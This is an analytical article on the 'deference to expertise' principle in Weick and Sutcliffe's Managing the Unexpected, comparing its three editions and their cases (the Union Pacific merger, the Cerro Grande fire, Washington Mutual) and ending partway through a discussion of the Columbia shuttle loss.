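# Deference to Expertise in Weick and Sutcliffe's Managing the Unexpected (2001, 2007 and 2015)

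## From underspecified structures to the fifth principle

Deference to expertise is the principle in organization theory that, when something unexpected happens, authority over the problem should pass to the people who know most about it, whatever their rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two American scholars of organizations, made it the last of five principles in *Managing the Unexpected*, a book for managers published in 2001 and revised in 2007 and 2015. They drew all five from high reliability organizations (HROs), which constantly work under trying conditions yet have fewer accidents than would be expected. Their examples include nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power plants, hospital emergency departments and wildland fire crews.

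In 1999, two years before the book's first edition, Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published a version of the principle under the name "underspecification of structures". "Deference to expertise" isn't quite equivalent, because it describes how people in an organization behave rather than how the organization is built.

### The Berkeley studies and the five principles

Research on HROs began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, after a run of disasters that seemed to have organizational causes, including the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued that accidents are a normal occurrence in complex systems with tightly linked parts. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, whom Weick soon joined, instead looked for organizations that seemed bound to fail but had not. They chose three, as Roberts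 recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. None of these can learn its main task by trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance to try again.

The group mostly watched people work, because interviews and questionnaires require a researcher to know roughly what goes on in a place already, and there was no literature to learn this from. Observation gave rich descriptions but a weak basis for causal claims. Roberts concedes that most HRO researchers still pick cases because they already think them reliable, and that the early team studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations rather than the whole ship. A habit common on well-run carriers might be just as common on badly run ones. So the carrier studies can show that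 loose authority is compatible with a good record in dangerous work, but not that it produces that record.

The five principles came from this material. Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. Reluctance to simplify means distrusting familiar diagnoses and keeping a fuller picture of events than most organizations do. Sensitivity to operations means watching the front line closely enough to correct small errors before they pile up. Commitment to resilience means having the skills to keep errors small and to improvise when they happen anyway. Deference to expertise means letting the people who know most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. Weick and Sutcliffe call the combined practice mindful organizing, meaning a group's shared ways of noticing small signs of trouble early and acting on them. In 1999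 the term was "collective mindfulness".

In 2007 Weick and Sutcliffe put the first three principles under anticipation, the capacity to see trouble coming, and the last two under containment, the capacity to limit it once it has begun. They write that a diversity of expertise helps an organization notice more and also helps people do more with the complexities they have already spotted. The second benefit suggests why deference belongs with containment, since by the time anyone asks who should have authority over a problem, somebody has already seen it.

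The division isn't strict, and the authors say only that the principles "mainly" sort this way. A junior employee who expects to be heard will probably report things sooner, which is anticipation. But deference and resilience were closely related well before 2007. According to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a digest of the 1999 paper, resilience already included informal networks of knowledgeable people who gather to deal with a problem and disperse when it passes.

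### How a rigid hierarchy enlarges an error

In the 1999 paper, an underspecified structure leaves open who decides, so that a problem can reach the person able to handle it. The paper does not recommend vague jobs or vague training. Formal ranks stay in place, and The Field Guide describes them as deliberately subordinated to expertise.

The case for leaving open who decides starts with what happens when each kind of decision belongs to a fixed post. Suppose someone near the top makes a small mistake, such as a wrong assumption in a plan. People below work within the plan and have no authority to reopen it, so the mistake reaches them uncorrected. They then make small mistakes of their own. According to the 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, errors from higher levels combine with errors from lower ones, and the resulting problem is bigger, harder to comprehend and more prone to escalate.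 The people at the bottom can see this problem but aren't entitled to act on it.

The opening case of Managing the Unexpected fits this pattern closely, although the book doesn't present it in quite this way. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned fire of 300 acres at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico, to burn off fuel that might feed a larger one. The error from above was that someone had posted the wrong scale for rating a burn's complexity, and nobody at the five federal wildland agencies had noticed. Mike Powell, the burn boss in charge of the fire, applied the wrong scale correctly and got a rating of low to moderate. The right scale would have given moderate to high. Powell was qualified for low-complexity burns but not high-complexity ones, and a higher rating would also have called for more people on the hill and on standby.

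The crew could not put out the inner edge of the first strip they burned, so Powell let it burn inward. Around midnight, Powell sent an exhausted crew and five others down the mountain for their safety, which left six people to hold a surprisingly active fire. At 3:00 a.m. Powell phoned for a fresh crew of twenty. The dispatcher had no power to approve this and would have to ask a supervisor, who came in at 7:00. When the two sides argued about the request that morning, dispatch held that standby crews were available only after someone declared the fire escaped, while Powell's side wanted a crew to keep it from escaping. The crew arrived at 11:00. The fire escaped at 1:00 p.m., and two days later high winds drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

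Nobody can know whether a looser structure would have saved the town, because the winds came on Sunday and were unusually strong. But it would have replaced the rule that tied approval to one supervisor with something like "whoever can judge this request, answer it". Powell did look for help informally, by phoning acquaintances through the night, and found a two-person engine crew who came at 6:00. Problems reach someone who can solve them in roughly the same way in an underspecified structure. Someone notices trouble and passes it along by whatever route is open, and people who can't judge it hand it on until it reaches a person who can. There, that person may also commit resources, whereas Powell's acquaintances could commit only themselves.

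The Field Guide observes that the process works only where lower-status members can speak about and act on what they notice without waiting for permission.

### The garbage can and what it lacks

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) took their picture of loose structure from a theory of how universities make decisions. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described what they called organized anarchies. These organizations have inconsistent and ill-defined preferences, their members don't understand the organization's processes, and people drift in and out of decisions. Four streams run through them more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants, and choice opportunities, which are occasions when somebody expects a decision. Each choice opportunity is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have to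 hand, and the outcome depends a good deal on who happens to be there.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a small computer simulation with ten choices, ten participants and twenty problems, run over twenty time periods. Two tables of ones and zeros represent the organization's structure. In the decision structure, the entry d<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if participant i may take part in choice j, and 0 if not. In the access structure, a<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if problem i may attach itself to choice j. An unsegmented access structure is all ones. In a hierarchical one, the most important problems can reach all ten choices and the least important can reach only one. In a specialized one, every problem has exactly one choice open to it. Participants spend energy on choices, and a choice gets made once

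0.6 × (energy spent on it so far) ≥ (total energy its attached problems require),

where 0.6 is a fixed discount for the difficulty of finding solutions.

In these terms, an underspecified structure is a decision table with more ones in it. The HRO theorists could take from the model the ideas that authority is a kind of access, which an organization can widen or narrow, and that a problem and a person can meet without anybody having planned it. These ideas are attractive for a carrier or a reactor control room, where no one can assign some problems in advance because they have never occurred before and no one has imagined them.

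Adding more ones won't make an organization reliable, though. Each participant in the simulation puts energy into whichever eligible choice is closest to completion. The model doesn't represent what participants know, so an hour of an ignorant person's energy counts the same as an hour of an expert's. Decisions that resolved the problems attached to them were not the most common kind, except when access was tightly restricted or, in some runs, when the workload was light. A safety manager who read only the 1972 paper might reasonably conclude that structures should be specified more fully.

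The deliberate version therefore needs a shared habit of sending problems to people with the relevant knowledge, which the garbage can lacks. It also needs most features of an organized anarchy to be absent. A carrier's crew agree that they want to launch and land aircraft without killing anyone. They have drilled the work, although Weick and Sutcliffe grant that people who run such systems never understand them completely. Only fluid participation remains from the organized anarchy, and only for some decisions and some of the time.

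### Decisions on the flight deck

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, with clear chains of command and more power to enforce them than any civilian employer has. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts expected to find it run by formal orders and salutes, but in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) they reported some surprise at how flexible the daily work was. Because events on a flight deck can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first.

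Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994), in *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, found the same thing on two nuclear-powered carriers, where men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. Weick and Sutcliffe later quoted their description of decisions that "search" for the expert and migrate around the organization until they reach a person with specific knowledge of the event. "Search" here is a metaphor for people asking around. Roberts and her co-authors say this happens when the problem is unique and the decision needs to be accurate. Both conditions seem necessary, because a standing rule would cover a familiar problem, and the officer in charge could guess if accuracy didn't matter much.

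The 1999 paper retells a story that shows how this works. A sailor on a carrier lost a tool, which was dangerous because a jet engine can suck in loose metal from the flight deck. At first only the sailor knew of the loss, so one of the most junior people aboard knew more about this hazard than a captain with thirty years at sea. The sailor also had good reason to keep quiet, because the sailor had caused the problem and reporting it would stop the whole ship's work. The sailor reported it anyway. The report grounded all the ship's aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation.

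The Field Guide files the story under preoccupation with failure, as an example of rewarding people who report their own mistakes. It belongs there, but it also shows how little authority has to move for the fifth principle to work. The sailor's knowledge settled only that flying could not safely go on. The officers responsible presumably still decided where to send any aircraft already in the air and when to resume. The authority that reached the bottom of the hierarchy was the authority to stop. Because a needless launch can kill a crew, while a needless halt wastes time and fuel, it makes sense to give out the power to halt far more freely than the power to proceed.

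Authority on a carrier is flexible only some of the time. In a 1991 article on the same research, La Porte and Paula Consolini distinguished three operating modes, each with its own pattern of authority. In normal operations, the ship runs by rank and procedure. In high-tempo operations, when aircraft are launching and landing in quick succession, rank matters less and people defer to whoever has the skill for the task. In an emergency, such as a fire on deck, the crew switch to roles they have rehearsed.

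Later summaries tend to blur the last two conditions. In the list of early findings that Roberts reproduces from a 2011 review by Chrysanthi Lekka, decisions migrate to experts in both "emergencies and high-tempo operations", and hierarchy is kept for routine. But a rehearsed emergency drill is about as specified as a structure can get, because everyone knows beforehand who does what. When the crew already know what kind of disaster they face, they go to their stations instead of searching for an expert. If La Porte and Consolini are right, decisions migrate mostly in the middle condition, where work is fast and varied and nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

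### What the new name changed

The idea had lost its structural label by the time it reached managers. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a set of slides adapted from the 2001 edition, calls it "willingness to organize around expertise", which is about halfway between the two names. The opening chapter of the 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* calls the principle deference to expertise and doesn't use the word "underspecification". It still uses some structural language, such as the statement that HROs push decision making "down and around".

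The new name is arguably more accurate. A carrier's formal structure clearly specifies ranks and chains of command, and Rochlin and colleagues noticed people behaving more flexibly than that structure would suggest. "Deference" describes this well because it implies a superior who could decide but chooses not to. It is also something a manager can start doing right away, which is hard to say of underspecification.

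The newer name has a drawback when it is used to explain failures. In discussing the New Mexico fire, Weick and Sutcliffe write that a dispatcher who waits for a superior until 7:00 a.m. "clearly defers to authority rather than to expertise". That makes the failure sound like the choice of one person, a temporary member of staff. The 1999 name would draw attention to the approval rule, which gave the power to release a crew to someone who was not at work. A dispatcher more willing to defer to expertise would still have lacked the power to send anyone. A reader who takes deference purely as an attitude could train every dispatcher in it and leave the rule unchanged.

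The new name also obscures the operating modes. A structure can specify when authority shifts, so that one pattern holds in port and another during flight operations. An attitude of deference doesn't specify this, and the phrase itself doesn't indicate when rank should take over again.

Sutcliffe seems to have been partly drawn back to the older idea. A later chapter, which Roberts quotes, keeps the familiar names for the first four principles but calls the fifth "flexible decision structures that migrate problems to pockets of expertise".

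## How the 2001, 2007 and 2015 editions state the principle

Each edition of *Managing the Unexpected* opens with a chapter that introduces the five principles and applies them to one organization's failure. Weick and Sutcliffe make two claims about deference to expertise in all three chapters: HROs push decision making "down and around", and authority migrates to the people with the most expertise, regardless of rank. Between editions, they cut much of the text around these claims and replaced the case that illustrates them.

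### What the authors kept and cut

The 2001 edition also makes two points that are missing from the overview in later editions. First, the expert may be someone with longer tenure, which makes sense on an aircraft carrier, where a chief petty officer has often done a job for far longer than the young officer who outranks them. Second, how decisions migrate depends on the organization's operating mode, so the 2001 edition states when the principle applies.

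Weick and Sutcliffe still taught the principle with that condition in 2004, when they spent four days with 85 people at a workshop on planned burning. The workshop record, the USDA Forest Service's *Managing the Unexpected in Prescribed Fire and Fire Use Operations* (2004), summarizes their view that decisions migrate to expertise during high-tempo times, "up as well as down". Readers who know only the phrase "down and around" can easily miss the upward direction.

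The opening chapter of the 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* omits both of the 2001 points. It includes a caveat that experience doesn't guarantee expertise, which is slightly at odds with the earlier remark about tenure, and the carrier researchers' description of decisions that "search" for an expert.

The 2015 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* also drops the caveat and the quotation, and it shortens the general statement of the principle to six sentences. Its opening chapter restores the operating modes, but under commitment to resilience. Weick and Sutcliffe write there that resilient actions vary with the mode and that people in HROs seldom doubt which mode they are in, but they don't connect the modes with who decides.

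The cuts make the principle sound more general than the evidence supports. Without a condition, "Decisions are made on the front line" seems to apply on quiet days as well as busy ones, but the carriers that inspired the idea ran by rank on quiet days. A manager who read only the 2015 overview could reasonably conclude that an HRO is permanently decentralized.

### From half a chapter to a whole one

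The later treatment of deference grew as the overview shrank. In 2007 deference took up about eight pages of a chapter, *Principles of Containment*, that it shared with commitment to resilience. Weick and Sutcliffe begin the chapter by explaining that foresight has limits, so precautions sometimes fail, events begin to escalate, and people then need some way to cope.

The 2015 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* gives each principle its own chapter. According to the preface, the purpose is to show the context that supports each principle, the complications it brings and how an ordinary organization might use it. The chapter on deference runs from page 112 to page 128, roughly double the earlier length, with separate sections on the properties of deference, refinements to the idea, professionals, the necessary mind-set and practice.

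That chapter, *Principle 5*, opens with an epigraph that pokes fun at the principle. In it, Neil Agnew, Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes list snake oil salesmen and television evangelists alongside radiologists and computer scientists. All of them meet the minimum criterion of expertise because they have a constituency that takes them for experts. The epigraph is a welcome start, because the overviews mostly assume that people can tell who the expert is. Weick and Sutcliffe then describe how people who meet a surprise either find their own way back to the expected course of events or turn to somebody who can help. In this account, deference can start with whoever has the problem, without waiting for a superior to give up a decision.

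The 2015 preface also breaks most clearly with the structural language of 1999. In it, Weick and Sutcliffe warn readers not to confuse organizing with organizational design, and add that organizing, as they discuss it, often amounts to workarounds that flawed formal designs make necessary. On this view, people defer to expertise in spite of the organization chart. Whether that is enough depends on the case, and the three cases differ more than the nearly constant wording suggests.

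### Union Pacific and the Englewood yard

The 2001 case is a railroad merger. Union Pacific bought Southern Pacific in 1996, and within about a year freight traffic around Houston was badly congested. Much of the trouble centred on Englewood, a Houston yard that had belonged to Southern Pacific. In a yard like this, crews break up arriving trains and sort the cars into new ones. If cars arrive faster than crews can send them out, the tracks fill, leaving less room to sort and slowing the work further. Trains then wait on the main line, where they block other trains.

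In Weick and Sutcliffe's account, Union Pacific's top managers ran the Englewood yard without heeding the Southern Pacific people who were experts on it. Those people presumably knew roughly how much traffic the yard could take and what to do when it began to fill.

This case fits the wording of the principle better than either of its successors. Pushing decisions down would have moved authority from people far away to those close to the trains, who had the knowledge. The remark about tenure also fits, since Southern Pacific's staff had worked in that yard longer than anyone from the company that bought the railroad.

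Union Pacific's managers did have a reason for not listening, though. Southern Pacific was the weaker railroad, with poor finances and a reputation for bad service, and a buyer in that position naturally expects to replace the seller's methods. The managers would have had to see that people from a failing company could still be the best authorities on one of its yards. The phrase "regardless of rank" doesn't quite cover this case. The experts had lost standing because their side had lost, which can happen to people of any rank.

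### Cerro Grande and Paul Gleason

The 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* replaced the railroad example with the Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico. Its example of too little deference is the dispatcher who waited for a supervisor. Weick and Sutcliffe reason that the person facing a fire knows more about its behaviour than any dispatcher, and that a temporary dispatcher knows less about local practice than a regular one. They accept that people can debate how forcefully Mike Powell, the burn boss, asserted that expertise at 3:00 a.m., but where the expertise lay seems to them much less debatable.

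The expertise on the fire was on the hill, but the dispatcher had to answer a question about releasing a crew, and the relevant expert on that may well have been the absent supervisor. The dispatcher also had little information. Weick and Sutcliffe grant that it isn't clear whether the dispatcher knew that Powell had sent an exhausted crew down the mountain. In follow-up comments to the 2004 workshop, which the USDA Forest Service published, Weick listed among the small things that went wrong a planned burn that nobody had entered in the dispatch log, an omission that makes it hard to defer to the experts on that fire.

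Paul Gleason, a celebrated firefighter, had come only to observe because he was due to run a later burn in the same area. When he returned to the hill at 6:00 on Friday morning, he found the fire moving faster than expected and no fresh crew on order. He called Roy Weaver, the superintendent of the monument, and after heated negotiations over who would pay, he got the promise of a crew for 9:00 and a helicopter soon afterwards. At 10:00 he took over as burn boss so that Powell could sleep. He commanded the response after the fire escaped and through Sunday's winds, until a full team could replace him.

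Authority migrated to the expert here, but the fire still escaped. Weick and Sutcliffe identify two problems. Gleason made good decisions, but others failed to carry out many of them. The crew promised for 9:00 came at 11:00, and the helicopter arrived without a bucket for dropping water. The people on the hill could give Gleason authority only over what they controlled themselves, and the fire required crews and aircraft that other offices controlled.

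The other problem is that people may have deferred to Gleason too much. If everyone assumes that a firefighter of such stature would spot anything amiss, they may watch less carefully and discount what they see themselves. Weick and Sutcliffe call this a remote possibility. The idea came from a workshop, according to the workshop record. On a visit to the site, Powell said that having Gleason there had raised his "comfort level". The next day a participant wondered whether people had deferred automatically, but admitted not knowing. Weick said that he had arrived with enormous respect for Gleason, but that the stories he heard on the hill suggested a dangerous line of thought, in which someone who was nervous saw that Gleason wasn't and concluded that they must be in good shape. He too called it only a possibility. Another participant disagreed, and thought that Gleason had been alert and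 right and had run into an unmindful bureaucracy. Gleason had died in February 2003, so he could not give his own view.

The evidence for over-deference is thin. Powell's remark shows that he felt reassured, but not that he or anyone else stopped looking. The bureaucratic explanation has more support, since the late crew and the missing bucket are on record. Still, the possibility of over-deference means that more deference isn't always better, which the Union Pacific case didn't show.

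The workshop also turned up experts whom the 2007 chapter leaves out. Weick and Sutcliffe describe the Sunday winds as unexpected. Yet two local speakers, John Hogan of the US Geological Survey and Craig Martin of Los Alamos County, explained that residents knew such gusts to be common near Cerro Grande in May. In their follow-up comments Weick and Sutcliffe treat this as a lesson about preoccupation with failure. It would serve at least as well as an example of the fifth principle, because the residents had useful knowledge and no rank in any of the fire agencies. (They were saying so after the fire, of course.)

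### Washington Mutual's risk officers

In the 2015 edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe use the example of Washington Mutual, an old American savings bank that had moved heavily into subprime mortgages, which are loans to people who don't qualify for ordinary ones. Federal regulators seized the bank on September 25, 2008. Weick and Sutcliffe treat what happened to its risk officers as the main sign that deference to expertise had declined.

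In 2004 James Vanasek, the chief risk officer, wrote to the underwriting and appraisal staff and urged them to be much more conservative, because house prices were rising to levels that could not last. He also tried and failed to limit "stated income" loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. In spring 2005 he warned the executive committee that the bank was about to take on more risk at exactly the wrong time. The committee didn't act, and he resigned soon afterwards. By the end of 2007, stated income loans made up half of the bank's subprime loans and 90 percent of its home equity loans.

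His successor, Ron Cathcart, did no better. In late 2006 Cathcart raised the official rating of mortgage market risk to the second-highest level, with modest effect. When he told Kerry Killinger, the chief executive, that a regulator was about to downgrade the bank, Killinger said he didn't like to hear bad news and left before Cathcart had finished replying. From late 2007 the bank kept Cathcart out of board meetings.

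"Decisions are made on the front line" is poor advice for this bank. Its front line was the people who sold and approved loans, and they were already making bad decisions. In 2003 the compliance department reviewed 270 loans from Long Beach Mortgage, the bank's subprime lender, and found critical errors in 40 percent of them. The bank had told staff in an internal flyer that "a thin file is a good file". Giving these people more discretion would probably have led to files with even less documentation. Vanasek and Cathcart were senior specialists, so for them to prevail, authority had to move sideways from the executives who wanted growth, or upwards from the people approving loans. "Around" can cover the sideways move, and the workshop's "up as well as down" would have covered the upward one.

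People lower in Washington Mutual did have knowledge that mattered. Kevin Jenne, who worked in market research, filmed 80 hours of conversations with borrowers at high risk of default and found that they had no idea how their adjustable-rate loans worked. Many thought the smallest permitted payment was all they owed each month, but it didn't even cover the interest, so their debt was growing. Somebody with the power to stop the loans needed this information. The bank's front line is better described as a source of evidence than as the right place for the decision.

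Washington Mutual also didn't have to search for its experts, as a carrier's crew may when a problem is novel. It had appointed them, given them titles and received their warnings in writing. The carrier quotation would therefore have suited this case badly, whatever the reason for cutting it. The remaining advice is close to telling executives to listen to their risk department, which is sensible but much less distinctive than the idea that authority moves with the problem.

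The bank's design does more to explain why nobody listened. Every risk officer reported both to the chief risk officer and to the head of the business unit whose risks the officer was supposed to check. Because sales and growth were the priority, the unit head had more power. Weick and Sutcliffe report this arrangement under sensitivity to operations, but it also matters for deference, because experts answered partly to the people they might have to overrule. Radian Guaranty, an outside insurer, examined a sample of the bank's loans in 2006 and judged them unacceptable and ineligible for insurance, and it didn't need Killinger to agree. The bank's own specialists could only advise, and giving them a similar power to refuse would have meant changing the formal design, which the 2015 preface treats as separate from Weick and Sutcliffe's subject.

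### Fish in a barrel

Weick and Sutcliffe knew how all three stories ended before they analysed them. That makes it easy to find an ignored expert, since large organizations contain people who disagree, and after a disaster some of them turn out to have been right. If Englewood had kept moving, Southern Pacific's staff might seem to have clung to the habits of a failing railroad. The Gleason example shows how much freedom the analyst has. Weick and Sutcliffe find too little deference in the dispatcher and perhaps too much in the crew, and probably any escaped fire could be described in one of those ways.

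Weick and Sutcliffe raise a version of this objection themselves in 2015, conceding that their analysis of the bank may look like shooting fish in a barrel, with obvious shortcomings and a guaranteed moral. They reply that they are trying to create the fish in the barrel. People in real organizations face fluid, unlabeled situations, and what seems obvious to one person confuses another. The five principles serve as the barrel by putting a boundary around events that might be threatening, so that people notice surprises sooner and can handle them more easily.

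This is a fair account of what the principles are for, and it answers the objection that the cases are too easy to be instructive, but not the objection that they rely on hindsight. The principles are useful only if they catch more real trouble than false alarms, and three disasters can't establish that. We would also want to know about cases where managers overruled an expert and nothing bad happened, or deferred to one and regretted it.

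The fire workshop suggests how common such cases might be. Tim Sexton, who managed the fire use program at the USDA Forest Service, told participants that fewer than 2 percent of planned burns escape. One participant called the dispatch office's response a significant systemic failure, then mentioned having dealt with the same thing several times at home. Dispatchers elsewhere had presumably made burn bosses wait too, usually without a town burning down as a result. Several of the professionals who walked the site said they would have lit the fire themselves. Weick and Sutcliffe acknowledge this side of the matter. In 2007 they quote the board of inquiry's finding that the judgments at Cerro Grande were not unreasonable given what people knew before the burn. They open the last chapter of the 2015 edition, *Sustaining Sustained Performance*, with a remark by Richard Cook and David Woods that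 attributing error once the outcome is clear is a social and psychological judgment, and never purely technical.

Washington Mutual is the case least open to the hindsight objection, because Vanasek's warnings came before house prices fell. He wrote to his staff in 2004 and to the executive committee in spring 2005. In June 2006, the median price of existing homes fell year on year for the first time in 11 years. Vanasek's job had also identified him as an expert before anyone knew the outcome. But his 2004 memo shows why deferring to him would have been hard at the time. He wrote that there had been so many warnings of a housing bubble that everyone now tended to ignore them, because so far it had not happened. An executive who had deferred to the earliest of those warnings would have given up years of profitable lending before being proved right.

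## Expertise distinguished from rank, experience and reputation

Weick and Sutcliffe use "expertise" to mean knowledge of the particular problem at hand. The 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* borrows the carrier researchers' phrase for it, "specific knowledge of the event". This is narrower than being good at a job. A technician who has just heard a pump start to sound different has some of this knowledge, but a world authority on pumps has none until someone tells them about the problem. Weick and Sutcliffe also want organizations to monitor "shifting locations of expertise", because the person who knows most may change as the problem develops.

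People can't observe this knowledge directly, so they usually judge it by a colleague's rank, experience or reputation. These signs accompany knowledge often enough to be useful, but a colleague can have any of them without having the knowledge.

### Rank and deferring downward

Rank determines who may give orders. It is somewhat related to knowledge, because organizations promote people partly for competence and senior people can see across several units. But people defer to their superiors without encouragement, if only because superiors control their careers, so knowledge at the bottom of a hierarchy is more likely to go unused than knowledge at the top.

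The 2007 chapter *Principles of Containment* stresses deferring to people of lower rank, with the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as its example. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, people at the plant remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way it could fail. A failure that no procedure covers will therefore eventually occur, and the first person to encounter it will probably be a technician or an operator. A manager who keeps the decision has to make it from a second-hand report.

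In *Negotiating the Meaning of Team Expertise*, Minei and Bisel (2012) point out that junior firefighters, who enter a burning building first, understand the incident more fully than the senior officers, who mostly stay outside. But an officer outside may know better which other crews are free, and the first person to notice something may not be able to interpret it. The case for deferring to lower ranks is strongest on what is happening, and weaker on what it means or what to do about it.

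### The argument about experience

Weick and Sutcliffe's argument that experience isn't expertise takes only two sentences in the 2007 edition. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People often have the same experience over and over.
2. All too often they do little to elaborate those repetitions. They don't work out, say, how one case differed from the last.
3. Repetition without that work adds little to what a person can tell about a new event.
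4. So somebody can have a great deal of experience and not much expertise.

The book never states that repetition adds little, but its argument depends on this claim. The claim would be false of routine tasks, where repetition makes people faster and steadier, but it is more plausible for unexpected events, which by definition differ from what people have met before. HROs distrust familiar diagnoses because events that look alike can differ in deeper ways, and a long career of similar events can make those differences easier to miss.

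Weick and Sutcliffe conclude that experience doesn't guarantee expertise, but they leave open whether it is necessary for expertise, or is the best clue to it that an outsider has. They clearly value experience, since they also say that HROs put a premium on people whose experience is "deep and varied". Variety matters because it forces people to compare cases.

Short summaries of the principle tend to conflate expertise and experience. One on the website of the University of Michigan's business school, also titled *Managing the Unexpected* and carrying Weick and Sutcliffe's names, advises managers to hand leadership to whoever has "the greatest expertise and experience". It doesn't say whom to choose when one person has the expertise and another has the experience. It also advises against using rank and status as the "sole basis" for choosing who decides, which is much weaker than "regardless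 of rank". The summary dates from around the time of Enron's collapse, some years before the 2007 edition added its warning about experience. *Organizing for Reliable Work* likewise speaks of matching "experience with problems".

A 2017 article in CLN, a magazine for clinical laboratories, still treats experience as expertise, despite the warning against doing so. It recommends that when a main instrument breaks down, the laboratory should rely on its front-line staff, who "have faced the problem before". This is sound advice for a broken instrument, because such breakdowns recur and the staff know where the backup is and whom to call. But recurring problems need deference least, because a supervisor could write down what the staff did last time.

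### Reputation, credibility and the expert who would have known

Reputation is other people's belief that someone is an expert. Snake oil salesmen can have it as well as radiologists, as in the epigraph to *Principle 5*, so a buyer can't use it to tell them apart. *Why should I listen to you?* describes how people choose which expert to heed as a "negotiation of expert status". Minei and Bisel argue that influential team members find it easier to get others to see them as experts. If so, rank can produce reputation, and a team that believes it has stopped deferring to rank may still be doing so indirectly, by deferring to people whose reputation comes from their rank.

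The 2007 edition distinguishes deference to expertise from deference to experts. In *Principles of Containment*, Weick and Sutcliffe treat expertise as relational. In their account, it is an assembly of knowledge, experience, learning and intuition that one person seldom has in full, and it comes into play only when somebody else asks for it, accepts it, changes it or rejects it. Deferring to an expert means accepting one person's verdict, whereas deferring to expertise may mean combining what a technician saw, what an engineer calculated and what a retired colleague remembers, and basing the decision on the result even if none of them would have reached it alone.

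Credibility is other people's readiness to act on what a person reports. Without it, a technician's knowledge changes nothing. Like reputation, it consists of other people's beliefs. If there is a useful difference, it is that colleagues can base credibility on a record of particular reports that turned out right, whereas a reputation can rest on a title or on fame in a neighbouring field.

Experts can also mislead themselves. The sociologist Ron Westrum used the term "fallacy of centrality" for the assumption that because I don't know about something, it can't be going on. His example was battered child syndrome. In 1946 the radiologist John Caffey described infants with unexplained fractures and bleeding around the brain, but American doctors did not generally accept until the early 1960s that parents were causing such injuries. Paediatricians could reason that they would have heard if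 parents were doing this. Experts are more prone to this inference than novices, who have no reason to expect that they would have heard. Colleagues can also assume that something isn't happening because an expert doesn't know about it, which was the worry about Paul Gleason at Cerro Grande.

By the 2015 edition, Weick and Sutcliffe had moved further from treating expertise as something a person has. *Principle 5* opens with how people express expertise when something unexpected happens. It rightly gives professionals a separate section, because a licence works partly as a rank and partly as a reputation. A licence certifies that its holder passed a test in a field, perhaps long ago, but not that they know about the event in front of them.

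### Columbia: whose judgement counted

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a hard test for these distinctions, because NASA had plenty of experts and its managers did defer to one. About 82 seconds after lift-off on January 16, 2003, a large piece of foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Tiles on the wing's underside and the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels that formed its leading edge protected it from the heat of re-entry. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reconstructed what people at NASA had said to one another after the strike.

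The shuttle's managers relied on the judgement of Calvin Schomburg, an engineer at the Johnson Space Center who had close connections to them and whom they regarded as an expert on the heat shield. On January 21 he wrote to colleagues that the shield had taken a hit and that it "should not be a problem". Three senior managers, including Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, cited his advice that any tile damage could be left to maintenance after landing and that they didn't need pictures of the wing.

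He did know about tiles. In an e-mail the next day, he explained that a large enough piece of foam could destroy the shuttle if it hit one of perhaps 200 to 400 critical tiles out of 23,000. He expected milder damage, a gouge about an inch deep across two or three tiles, because that had happened the "two or three times" a piece this large had struck before. He was relying on experience of very few strikes in place of expertise.

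But the foam had broken the leading edge. According to the board's synopsis, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, superheated air entered during re-entry through the fatal breach near RCC panel 8. CAIB notes that Schomburg was not an expert on RCC and that neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between tiles and panels. For example, Lambert Austin, another manager, listed the RCC panels among the areas most at risk in an e-mail to Ham, then added that Schomburg could give her "a much better rundown".

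Asking the RCC specialist, instead of deferring to someone with a reputation in another field, would have produced the same wrong answer. On January 17, before any analysis had started, a contractor's manager reported that Mike Gordon, the subsystem manager for RCC, agreed that the piece didn't look big enough to pose a serious threat.

The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who analysed the strike, didn't find the breach either. They used a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Its makers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the team estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but didn't consult more experienced colleagues in California. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted this because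 the program usually overestimated penetration.

For the panels, the team used a similar method that engineers had calibrated with ice. Under that method, debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it wouldn't penetrate. Some engineers were uncomfortable with that inference.

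Unlike the managers, the team had a fair idea of how little anyone knew. Rodney Rocha, its co-chair, warned that without better pictures the answers could range from acceptable to "horrible". Rocha was NASA's designated chief engineer for the heat shield, so by title he had at least as good a claim to be heard as Schomburg. Three requests for pictures were in circulation by then, and on January 22 NASA asked the US military for help and cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no, but she never asked the team. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, said he would defer to shuttle management.

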